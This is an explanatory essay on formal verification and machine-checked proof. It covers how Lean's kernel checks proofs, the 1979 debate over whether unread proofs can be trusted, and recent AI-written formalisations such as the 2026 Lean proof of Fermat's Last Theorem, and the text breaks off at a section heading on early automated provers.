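# Why verification researchers distrusted automated proof, and what that says about trusting machine-generated proofs

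## What is a machine-checked proof, and what has to be trusted?

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that uses formal proofs to show that programs, hardware and theorems are correct. A formal proof is written in a precise logical language, and every step follows a fixed rule, so a computer can check each step without understanding the subject.

Unlike a machine-checked proof, an ordinary mathematical proof is prose written for other mathematicians, who fill in the gaps from experience. It counts as correct once enough experts find it convincing. This usually works, but John Harrison recalls in *Formal Proof* (2008) that mathematicians accepted an 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ) for a decade before anyone noticed the flaw.

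The same worry is stronger for software, because a correct program must work on every possible input and testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Harrison illustrates the risk with Fermat's guess that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The guess holds for n = 0 through 4 but fails at n = 5, where the result is divisible by 641. Formal verification requires a proof instead of a set of successful test cases. The proof needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program should do or what a theorem asserts. For a sorting program, the specification might say that for every list, the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order.

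An automated prover is a program that searches for a proof by itself. SAT solvers do this for formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", and SMT solvers add arithmetic and other subject matter. A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs that a person or another program builds in it. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean are proof assistants. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians.

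### A small proof from start to finish

Take the claim that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold, where p and q are any two statements. Nobody needs a computer for this, so it is easy to see what the computer does. In Lean the statement looks like this:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

`Prop` is Lean's word for propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies". So far there is a statement and no proof. A person or an AI model might supply one as follows:

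```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact And.right h
  · exact And.left h
```

`intro`, `apply` and `exact` are tactics, small programs inside a proof assistant that produce proof steps for the assistant to check. The first line assumes `p ∧ q` and names that assumption `h`, which leaves `q ∧ p` to prove. The second uses the rule that a proof of an "and" consists of a proof of each half, so two goals remain, `q` and then `p`. The last two lines prove these goals using the right half of `h` and then the left half. An author could replace all four lines with `grind`, a tactic that searches for a proof by itself using techniques from SMT solvers.

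The tactics leave behind a proof object, a complete written record of the formal proof that another program can store and check again:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

This looks like a piece of a computer program, and it is one. Programming languages use types to sort values, so that 7 is a number and "seven" is a piece of text. Lean treats a proposition as a type too, and the members of that type are the proofs of the proposition. One can therefore read `h : p ∧ q` as "h is a proof of p ∧ q". A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second. The proof object above is such a function, and Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, compares it to one that swaps the two elements of a pair. (The `@` signs only mean that every argument appears in full.)

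To check the proof, the kernel now only has to compute the type of this expression and compare it with the statement. The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that alone accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, sets out the rules, and this example needs only a few of them. For a name, the kernel looks up the type recorded in the library. For a function with an argument, it computes the argument's type and confirms that it is the type the function requires. For `fun`, it treats the input as an unknown of the declared type and computes the type of what follows.

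The library records three facts about "and", for any propositions a and b. `And.intro` takes a proof of a and a proof of b and gives a proof of `a ∧ b`. `And.left` takes a proof of `a ∧ b` and gives a proof of a, and `And.right` gives a proof of b. With these the check runs as follows:

| Part of the proof object | Type the kernel computes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| `h` | `p ∧ q` | nothing yet, since the `fun` line declares it |
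| `@And.right p q h` | `q` | `And.right p q` demands a proof of `p ∧ q`, and `h` is one |
| `@And.left p q h` | `p` | `And.left p q` demands a proof of `p ∧ q`, and `h` is one |
| `@And.intro q p` | `q → p → q ∧ p` | `q` and `p` must be propositions |
| the whole second line | `q ∧ p` | `And.intro q p` demands a proof of `q`, then a proof of `p`, and gets both |
| the whole expression | for all `p` and `q`, `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` | the statement of the theorem |

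The kernel accepts the theorem because the computed type in the last row agrees with the statement. Nothing in the computation depends on who or what wrote the proof.

Now suppose the author forgets to swap the halves:

```
@And.intro q p (@And.left p q h) (@And.right p q h)
```

`And.intro q p` demands a proof of `q` first, and `And.left` delivers a proof of `p`. Since p and q are arbitrary, no calculation turns one into the other, and the kernel rejects the proof. The author might try to get around this by writing `@And.intro p q` at the front. Then every argument fits, and the kernel computes the type `p ∧ q → p ∧ q`. This is a perfectly good proof of a theorem nobody asked for, and it fails at the final comparison. (In everyday use the author would hear of both mistakes earlier, from the elaborator, the much larger part of Lean that translates what people type into kernel expressions.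 The kernel runs its own test regardless.)

A rejection is a verdict on the proof only. The statement `and_swap` is as true as it was before the botched attempt.

### Finding and checking

The main reason to separate the program that finds a proof from the program that checks it is that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Harrison writes Proves(m, n) for "m is a valid proof of statement n". A mechanical procedure can decide whether this holds for any given m and n. Finding a proof means asking whether any m proves n, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every statement of standard first-order logic. A program can try m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it will eventually reach a proof if one exists, but if none exists it may run for ever.

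Finding a proof is also much harder than checking one when a proof does exist. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible moves at each. A blind search may have to try up to 10^20 sequences of moves, while a checker reads only 20 steps. People, too, can check proofs they would never have devised. Harrison retells the story of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came across Pythagoras's theorem in an open copy of Euclid, swore it was impossible, and then followed the references back from proposition to proposition until he believed it.

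Checking can be slow, though. A short proof can set off a long calculation, because the kernel may have to unfold definitions and compute to confirm that two expressions agree. Some proofs are also enormous. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described building and checking it in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog. The proof has over 13.4 million lines, and on a machine with 96 cores it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. But compiling includes rerunning all the tactics, and the kernel's checking can be a modest part of the work. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one new kernel rechecks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

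### What one false theorem would do

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and a soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Such a fault can do much more damage than a wrong entry in a table of logarithms. If the checker can also prove the false statement's negation, it has a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

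Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, shows how Lean can accept a proof of a false statement. Lean rejects the obvious attempt to prove that 2 = 3, but a user can declare 2 = 3 as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The user can then have Lean replace 2 with 3, which turns the goal 2 + 2 = 6 into 3 + 3 = 6. This is true by calculation, so Lean accepts the proof.

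A proof of 2 = 3 makes every other proposition provable too. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which should have no proofs, and it defines "not P" as "P implies `False`". Applying the ordinary proof that 2 is not equal to 3 to the bogus proof that 2 = 3 therefore yields a proof of `False`, and a rule called `False.elim` turns that into a proof of any proposition. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Fermat's Last Theorem would then have a one-line proof, and so would its negation. A soundness bug that let through a proof of 2 = 3 would have the same effect as the axiom, without anyone having declared it. A bug that let through another falsehood would do the same only if Lean could also refute that falsehood, as it can any incorrect arithmetic. Theorems proved without the bug would still hold, but acceptance by the kernel would no longer distinguish them from the rest, and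 someone would have to work out which proofs had used the bug.

### From an English claim to the word "verified"

The kernel's verdict in the example covers one thing, namely that a certain expression has a certain type. A good deal more stands between a claim in English and the word "verified":

1. The statement is a translation. Somebody turned the English claim into a formal one, and although the translation of "p and q" is nearly word for word, most are not. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, according to Lean's reference manual, but not that it is the statement its author intended.

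2. The definitions give the statement its meaning. The symbol `∧` means whatever the library's definition of `And` makes it mean, and a statement in advanced mathematics may rest on thousands of lines of definitions.

3. The axioms are what the system assumes without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4, and the third picks an element from any collection that has one. The proof object above uses none of them. As for whether Lean's logic could contradict itself, Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work by Werner and Carneiro. It showed that the logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is, once one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard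 axioms cannot prove they exist.

4. The proof has to be complete and correct, but nobody has to take this on trust, because the kernel checks it. The same goes for the tactics. A faulty tactic produces a faulty proof object, which the kernel rejects.

5. The kernel has to implement the rules of the logic faithfully. In Lean this can include fast arithmetic on large whole numbers, for which a kernel typically relies on a separate software library.

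6. The compiler and the hardware have to run the kernel faithfully, since the kernel is itself a program. Lean also permits proofs by "native evaluation", in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel takes the answer as given. Such proofs add Lean's own compiler to the things that must work.

7. For software there is also a model of the machine. Harrison draws a chain of four items: the actual requirements, the mathematical specification, the mathematical model and the actual system. A proof connects the two in the middle. That the specification captures what people wanted, and that the running system behaves like the model, are further claims which the proof does not touch. If the program is written in Lean, one compiler has to translate it into C and another has to translate the C into machine code, both without changing its meaning. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a list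 of such conditions by the Lean developer Mario Carneiro, which extends to the absence of "magnets on the hard drive or cosmic rays".

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to be reliable. It includes the kernel, the compiler that builds it, and the hardware it runs on. Tactics and automated provers stay outside it as long as they produce a proof object for the kernel to check. This arrangement is worthwhile only if the kernel is small enough.

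A learned system, a program such as a large language model whose behaviour comes from training on data, can now contribute to several of these layers. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote the proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days and some 43.1 million lines. AI also wrote definitions for this project. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-generated library that fix what the classification theorem means. Models also write statements. Taylor distinguishes autoformalisation, in which a model translates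 a piece of mathematics into Lean with little human input, from a variant in which a person guides the definitions and statements while the model writes the rest. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) recounts how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. AI has also contributed to the kernel layer. Since October 2026 Lean has shipped with an additional kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

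## Can a proof that nobody reads be trusted?

Axiom's classification proof is 43.1 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than 16 months, so nobody is likely to try. Long before AI models wrote proofs on this scale, some philosophers and computer scientists held that people are justified in believing a theorem because others read its proof, argue about it and put it to use. If they were right, a proof that nobody reads gives no reason to believe its theorem, however many checking programs accept it.

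### The four-colour theorem

The dispute began with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved at the University of Illinois in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time. They argued by contradiction, assuming that some maps need a fifth colour and considering one of these with as few regions as possible. They listed well over a thousand small clusters of regions, called configurations, and showed, largely by hand, that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that it cannot contain any. If it did, one could replace the configuration with something smaller to get a map with fewer regions, which would need only four colours. One could then convert that map's colouring into a four-colouring of the original, which contradicts the assumption.

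The computer did the swapping part, going through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around each configuration. No referee could repeat this by hand, because the largest rings had 14 regions, and such a ring can be coloured in 199,291 ways even if colourings that differ only by renaming the colours are counted as one.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color proof had made mathematics partly empirical. Mathematicians, he wrote, expect to be able to survey a proof, meaning to read it from beginning to end and take it in, but nobody had surveyed this one. They believed its central lemma because a computer had run a program and printed a result, which is the kind of evidence a physicist gets from an experiment. In his analogy, Martians so admire a mathematician called Simon that they come to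 accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. An appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon, but those reasons come from engineering and experience, not mathematics.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. This seems right, and it makes Tymoczko's conclusion less dramatic. A mathematician who works through a 200-page argument relies on memory and attention, and the evidence that these are reliable is empirical too. The important difference between checking by hand and by computer is then how often each goes wrong.

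### The argument of 1979

In the same year three computer scientists made a related case against verifying programs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem and concluded that nobody could come to believe a program verification in that way. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. A written proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. In their best example, an American and a Japanese team of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs. Each had every reason to look for a mistake in the other's, and neither found one. A third team then produced another proof, which supported the Americans.

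2. Confidence comes from what people do with a proof. The author explains it to colleagues and referees go over it. Other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it, connect it with other fields and use it in further proofs. Belief grows as long as no contradiction turns up.

3. People do this only for proofs that repay the effort. By one estimate mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, so readers choose the ones that look simple and attractive.

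4. Program verifications do not repay it. They are long without being deep. De Millo and colleagues imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, which nobody will ever sketch for a friend on a napkin.

5. Small verifications do not add up to large ones. Real software is full of patches, error messages and special cases (the payroll of the French railways had more than 3,000 pay rates), its specification keeps changing, and one altered line can wreck it. A verification of one program is therefore no help with the next, and no community of readers will form.

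6. A machine cannot take the readers' place. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anybody could build a fully automatic verifier, and they predicted that for a real program it would never print "VERIFIED". If it did, programmers would have to believe it on blind faith. They might also remove safeguards they thought they no longer needed. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had already left out special provision for errors at run time.

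They also argued that specifications pose a problem, because what people want from a program is informal, the program is formal, and no formal proof can cover the step from one to the other.

De Millo and colleagues accurately describe how mathematicians come to believe theorems, and program verifications are still dull. Their argument about machines is weaker. A reader who cannot face 20,000 lines of proof can study the program that checks them, and what the reader learns about it applies to every later proof it checks. Other people can try to break the checker, rewrite it in another language and use it for years. The checker can therefore go through the same social process as a theorem, and relying on it after that is not blind trust.

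### What the verifiers answered

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of reasoning about programs, attacked the 1977 conference version of the paper in a note titled *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He called the paper "very ugly" and said its picture of verification, with 66 lines of proof for each line of program, was a caricature. He wrote that researchers did exchange and criticise proofs about programs, and that the good proofs were short. De Millo and colleagues had also appealed to a result that some simple statements have only impossibly long formal proofs. Dijkstra thought this was irrelevant because a mathematician's task is to find the theorems that have concise proofs.

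Dijkstra's reply supports today's machine-written proofs less than its tone suggests. He agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing, so he is unlikely to have liked one of 43.1 million lines. He was defending short, elegant derivations that people write for other people. He therefore accepted that proofs need readers and denied only that verifications must put readers off.

The defence that covers unread proofs came from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters that the journal printed that November. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces. People once objected to compilers for much the same reasons, then learned to trust them. Maurer also answered the claim that small verifications cannot be combined into larger ones. Once somebody has proved that a subroutine meets its specification,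 the proof of the main program can rely on that specification and ignore the subroutine's insides. For the most common way of passing data, a program with n subroutines then needs only n + 1 separate verifications. Maurer also responded to the objection that formal proofs are hopelessly long, estimating that they are longer than ordinary ones by a factor of ten or a hundred, provided one may build on known results.

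Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International, argued in the same issue that a program tested on a few cases is like a geometry theorem before Euclid, supported by some diagrams. A theorem either follows from the axioms or it does not, and he did not think this should be "decided by a general election".

De Millo and colleagues answered that both men were confusing algorithms with programs. They asked whether Maurer, who had written happily about an 11-line sorting routine, would think as hard about a report writer in an accounting package. They also wrote that no objective evidence showed that verification found errors as well as ordinary testing did. Asking for such evidence was fair in 1979, when nobody had verified a large working system.

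De Millo and colleagues' prediction about communities has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts over 700 contributors to Mathlib and nearly 300,000 theorems, any of which a later proof can cite. These contributors do much of what De Millo and colleagues thought only informal mathematics could support. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, had already agreed that people develop proofs and programs socially, but argued that this does not conflict with formal verification and that formal verification should make such collaboration easier.

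### Where the referees gave up

In 2005, Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq. He followed a later version of the argument, published in 1997, which needs only 633 configurations. He wrote a program in Coq to examine them and proved that no smallest five-colour map can contain a configuration the program approves. He then had Coq's kernel run the program.

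Anyone who relied on Appel and Haken's proof had to trust a long case analysis done by hand and special-purpose programs written in assembly language. Gonthier's proof requires trust only in the statement of the theorem, the kernel and the equipment that runs it. Tymoczko's point still applies, because somebody still has to run a machine and believe its output. But the same kernel had by then checked a great deal of other mathematics, whereas Appel and Haken's programs had been used only for their one proof.

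The Kepler conjecture is a harder case for the idea that confidence in a proof comes from reading it. The conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of some 300 pages of text and a great deal of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years and could not certify it. According to *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019), the figure people remember for the referees' certainty is 99%. An editor wrote to Hales that the referees "have run out of energy", and the journal published the proof anyway.

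These readers were willing experts with years to check the proof, and mathematicians had cared about the problem for nearly four centuries. If the social process could not finish here, it will not finish for most long proofs. Hales turned to formal proof instead. Supplying the missing one per cent took a team working in HOL Light and Isabelle about 20 work-years, by Hales's count. They finished in 2014, with a formal proof of some 500,000 lines. The work was more than a formality, since a 2009 progress report by Hales and colleagues included a list of errata in the published proof.

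Most mathematicians had meanwhile come to accept computer-assisted proofs through less drastic measures. Klowden and Tao (2026) list some of these in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*: authors publish code that others can rerun, isolate the calculations in clearly stated lemmas, and supply extra data for sanity checks. They observe that these practices moved mathematics some way towards the standards of the natural sciences. Tymoczko had predicted roughly this change.

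### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

People wrote Gonthier's and Hales's formal proofs, but the Fermat proof that Anthropic published in September 2026 had almost no human authors. According to Anthropic's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set priorities and offered encouragement during the 11 days of work, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. However, the proof adapts 106 files from earlier human projects. Its theorems rest on about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

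Kevin Buzzard's slides for *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* put the ordinary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written out in full, at several thousand pages. At 35 lines per page, the Lean version would fill over 370,000 pages. That is roughly a hundredfold increase, close to the figure at which Maurer's 1979 guess ended.

Most people could not even run the check. Buzzard writes on Xena that when Anthropic asked him to look at the code, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic then lent him the 96-core machine, with 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can repeat the test in principle, but few mathematicians own such a computer, and being able to repeat it means less if they have to borrow the computer from the proof's author.

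Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a shared platform, each taking statements from a common tree. The platform marked a statement as proved if it followed from the statements below it. This did not show that the pieces fitted together or that no statements rested on one another in a circle, so the acceptance test was a separate recheck of the whole tree from its source. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it. Another tool, comparator, confirmed that the theorem proved is the same as Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

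The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, but these reviews were fallible. After one agent found a counterexample to a lemma, another admitted on the last day that it had approved the lemma. Such mistakes waste time but do not threaten the final theorem, because a false lemma has no valid proof for the kernel to accept. A referee who approves a false lemma in a journal article can do far more harm, because there may be no later check to catch the error.

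This unread proof is very strong evidence that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, though Lean's acceptance alone would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had a bug that let through a bogus proof of the same theorem. But a second kernel also accepted this proof, and the proof follows a published argument through intermediate results that number theorists know. It also contains some 29,500 theorems, which a trick that exploits a bug would not need, although their number alone cannot prove that none of them depends on a bug.

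In this case too, readers had checked a proof before the machine did. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to close it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. Mathematicians have accepted the result since 1995. Buzzard therefore thinks, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof, only what formalisation can now do. The formal proof is still a useful test of the method, because it independently confirmed the careful readers' verdict.

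### The old argument, restated in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and two of the three critics of 1979 resumed the argument (Perlis had died in 1990). In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. They argue that writing a proof now takes almost no effort while human attention is as scarce as ever, and that a company that publishes hundreds of papers at once expects mathematicians to sort them for free. They object to machine-checked proof on three grounds: specification, regress and utility.

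The skeptics' strongest argument is that even a flawless proof doesn't establish a conjecture if the model has mistranslated it into Lean. The risk depends on how hard the statement is to check. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and mentions only whole numbers and powers, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement in a minute. They still have to make sure that the variables can't be zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ would make the statement false. When a theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, nobody can check its statement quickly.

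DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the danger with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where the letters count corners, edges and faces. Euler's proof seemed fine until people thought of a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, and a cube with a hollow inside, for which it is 4. It took about a century of argument to settle what a polyhedron should be. But it was human readers who accepted a proof with a vague definition. A proof in Lean would have needed a precise definition from the start, and if that definition had included picture frames, there would have been no valid proof for the kernel to accept. Lean could not have determined which definition was worth having, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that people have to argue that out.

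They also predict that for truly interesting theorems "formal provers will always report *FAILED*". This repeats the forecast of 1979 and is now plainly wrong. Formal provers have accepted proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, which are interesting by any standard. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with their complaint that Lean accepts proofs too easily.

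A proof checker is software, so it also needs to be checked, and so does whatever checks it. DeMillo and Lipton write that accepting a Lean proof requires trusting the model's hidden reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that inspecting a program's source code is not enough to trust the program if the compiler may be corrupt.

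We don't need to trust the model's reasoning, since the kernel's verdict does not depend on it. We do need to trust the compiler and the kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people and AI agents found real bugs in Lean. DeMillo and Lipton attribute the account of this "summer of Lean soundness bugs" to Terence Tao, but Hales wrote the post they cite, and Tao only hosted it on his blog. The correction matters a little, because it means the bad news about Lean comes from someone who turned to formal proof after twelve referees could not certify his proof, and who values mathematics above all for its reliability.

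They fear a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma gets into a shared library and makes everything provable. The logic is sound, but it is not necessarily a reason to give up on checkers, and in 1979 they did not think it was. When a letter that November asked who would verify the verifier, De Millo and colleagues replied that the point was technically correct but did not necessarily make verification meaningless. That was the better answer, because each independent check can make an error less likely even though checking the checkers never ends in certainty.

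DeMillo and Lipton argue that even if the statement is right and the checker is perfect, a verified proof that nobody can read gives only one bit of information, yes or no. If a graduate student can learn nothing from the proof, they consider its utility "effectively zero".

A proof about software can be useful without giving anyone insight. Someone who relies on a compression library wants to know that it returns the data intact, and doesn't need the proof to explain why. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues described a numerical method called Reverse Cuthill–McKee, which worked better than its predecessor for years before anybody could explain why. Programmers sensibly used it anyway. De Millo and colleagues used this example to argue that useful things need no proof, but it shows equally well that people can have useful knowledge without understanding why it is true.

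Even in mathematics, "zero" understates the value of an unread proof. Mathematicians can use a true lemma without knowing why it holds, and Buzzard told Anthropic that AI formalisations are now robust enough to build on. He also expects them to reduce referees' work. Still, like DeMillo and Lipton, most mathematicians want more from a proof than permission to cite its conclusion.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

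The critics tend to confuse whether an unread proof can show that a theorem is true with whether it helps anybody understand the subject. DeMillo and Lipton move from the second question to the first when they write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". Hales's referees tried to find out whether the Kepler conjecture was true and could not, but a machine could.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two senses of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is something that a mechanical procedure can check, and a Lean proof meets this standard exactly. In the other sense, a proof is intelligible, meaning that it gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having the ideas, but with AI a proof can now be logical without being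 intelligible. They therefore describe OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as an answer but not yet a solution.

They see the opposite failure, an insight without a complete proof, as equally serious. In the 1970s and 1980s, William Thurston had a major insight into three-dimensional shapes and published incomplete proofs of it. Two critics later complained that such work could block progress in a field, because others could not safely build on the result and had little to gain from filling in the details of something already credited to Thurston. On this view, a formal proof and an inspiring sketch each do only half of what a proof should do.

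Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters for a practical reason, because people who lack it do not know which question to ask. Even when a mathematician correctly answers their precise question, they often turn out to have needed the answer to a different one. Cohn finds that current models solve problems much better than they explain them, and that going through their correct but messy arguments can be miserable work.

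Sphere packing illustrates his point. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's problem, which Cohn had tried to solve for years. Several people understood the proof within days, and within a week Cohn and three others were working with her to extend it to 24 dimensions. Hales's proof of the three-dimensional case led to nothing comparable. Lipton drew this contrast in 2019 and added that Viazovska's proof needed no "correctness checks". But a proof that is a pleasure to read can also be checked by machine, and hers since has been. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written formalisation of the 24-dimensional proof, about a week after announcing that the eight-dimensional one was complete.

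Understanding an argument is also some evidence that it is true, which is the best reason not to separate the two questions completely. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" that experienced mathematicians pick up from an argument before they have checked any of its steps. An argument with a clear strategy, which explains where the difficulty lies and how to get past it, will usually survive a misplaced sign because somebody can repair the step, while a long calculation without a strategy may not. AI models weaken this signal, since they can write a polished argument around a basic mistake. Their formal proofs may be what Klowden and Tao call "odorless", meaning correct but strangely unsatisfying. Mathematicians who can no longer rely on smell have more reason to want a proof checked by a kernel, so formal checking becomes more valuable as machine proofs become less enlightening.

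In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman is willing to believe what Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority. He borrows from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes the idea that deduction is a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean mechanises the skeptic's role, but its certificate does not train anyone to see why something is true. Friedman's teachers taught him to do that by challenging his claims, even those they did not doubt, so that he had to answer objections.

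Mathematicians already take most of what they know on authority, because nobody rechecks every theorem they cite. Accepting a proof because "Lean says" it is correct is also deferring to authority, as the comparison to "Simon says" suggests, but outsiders can test Lean. Friedman's stronger point is about what happens to people who stop questioning proofs for themselves, and even a better kernel would not help with that.

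Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates what they might miss. In his slides, Buzzard calls the theorem itself useless, with no applications, but credits the attempts to understand it with driving a great deal of number theory, some of it very useful. If a machine had printed an unreadable formal proof in 1950, mathematicians would have known that Fermat was right, but the proof would have given them none of that number theory. Perhaps they would have kept looking for a proof they could follow, as mathematicians have done for other theorems already proved. Gauss published several proofs of one favourite theorem, which now has more than two hundred. But Cohn notes that mathematicians give less credit for polishing or explaining a discovery than for making it. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly, and it will have to if machines make many of the discoveries.

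## Why did the builders of proof tools distrust automatic provers?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought program verification was a mistake. The people who built verification tools disagreed, but some of them had doubts about automated provers, and several came to doubt one they had built or used.

Early expectations for automatic provers were high. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theory Machine proved its first theorem, that a proposition which implies its own negation is false (Brian Hayes, American Scientist, 2002). Two years later Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem (quoted in Dean and Naibo, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, 2024). Neither had happened by 1968, though by then researchers had a much better way to search for proofs.

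### How resolution works, and how it gets out of hand

In 1965, John Alan Robinson published resolution, a method that proves a statement by contradiction using a single rule. The user supplies the assumptions and the negation of the statement as clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. When two clauses contain opposite alternatives, the prover removes that pair and combines the rest into a new clause. From "it is raining or the match is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet", it derives "the match is on or the road is wet". The empty clause has no alternatives and so cannot hold. Deriving it therefore gives a contradiction, which proves that the original statement follows from the assumptions.

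Suppose people stand in an endless queue, and anyone who hears a rumour passes it to the next person. Ann has heard it. To prove that the person two places behind her hears it too, the prover starts from three clauses:

1. Heard(ann)
2. not Heard(x), or Heard(next(x))
3. not Heard(next(next(ann)))

The x in the rule about passing the rumour on stands for anybody. Earlier provers had tried out values for such variables more or less one by one, and Robinson greatly improved on this by matching expressions to compute the right value. To use the rule against clause 3, the prover has to make next(x) the same as next(next(ann)), so x must be next(ann). That leaves "not Heard(next(ann))". Using the rule again with x as ann leaves "not Heard(ann)", which contradicts clause 1 and completes the proof in three steps.

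Robinson showed that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of these steps will reach the empty clause, but his method does not identify the sequence. If we replace clause 3 with "not Heard(bob)", where Bob is somebody the other clauses never mention, there is no proof to find. A prover that combines every possible pair will first derive that the person behind Ann has heard the rumour, and also that rumours travel two places. In the next round it derives that they travel three places and four, and so on. The clauses about the queue are all true but irrelevant to Bob, and their number doubles with each round, from two at the start to 2,048 after ten rounds and over two million after twenty.

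Researchers soon found ways to limit this. Under the "set of support" strategy, also from 1965, every step has to involve the negated goal or something derived from it. Nothing combines with the clause about Bob, so the search stops immediately. But often the goal itself leads to more and more subgoals. One example is the axiom that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. To show that a < c, a prover can use this axiom to look for some y between a and c, which gives it two inequalities to prove. It can then split each of these in the same way, with no natural place to stop. An ordinary mathematical problem may have dozens of axioms, several of which generate as many subgoals as this one.

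### Milner turns to the user, and de Bruijn starts there

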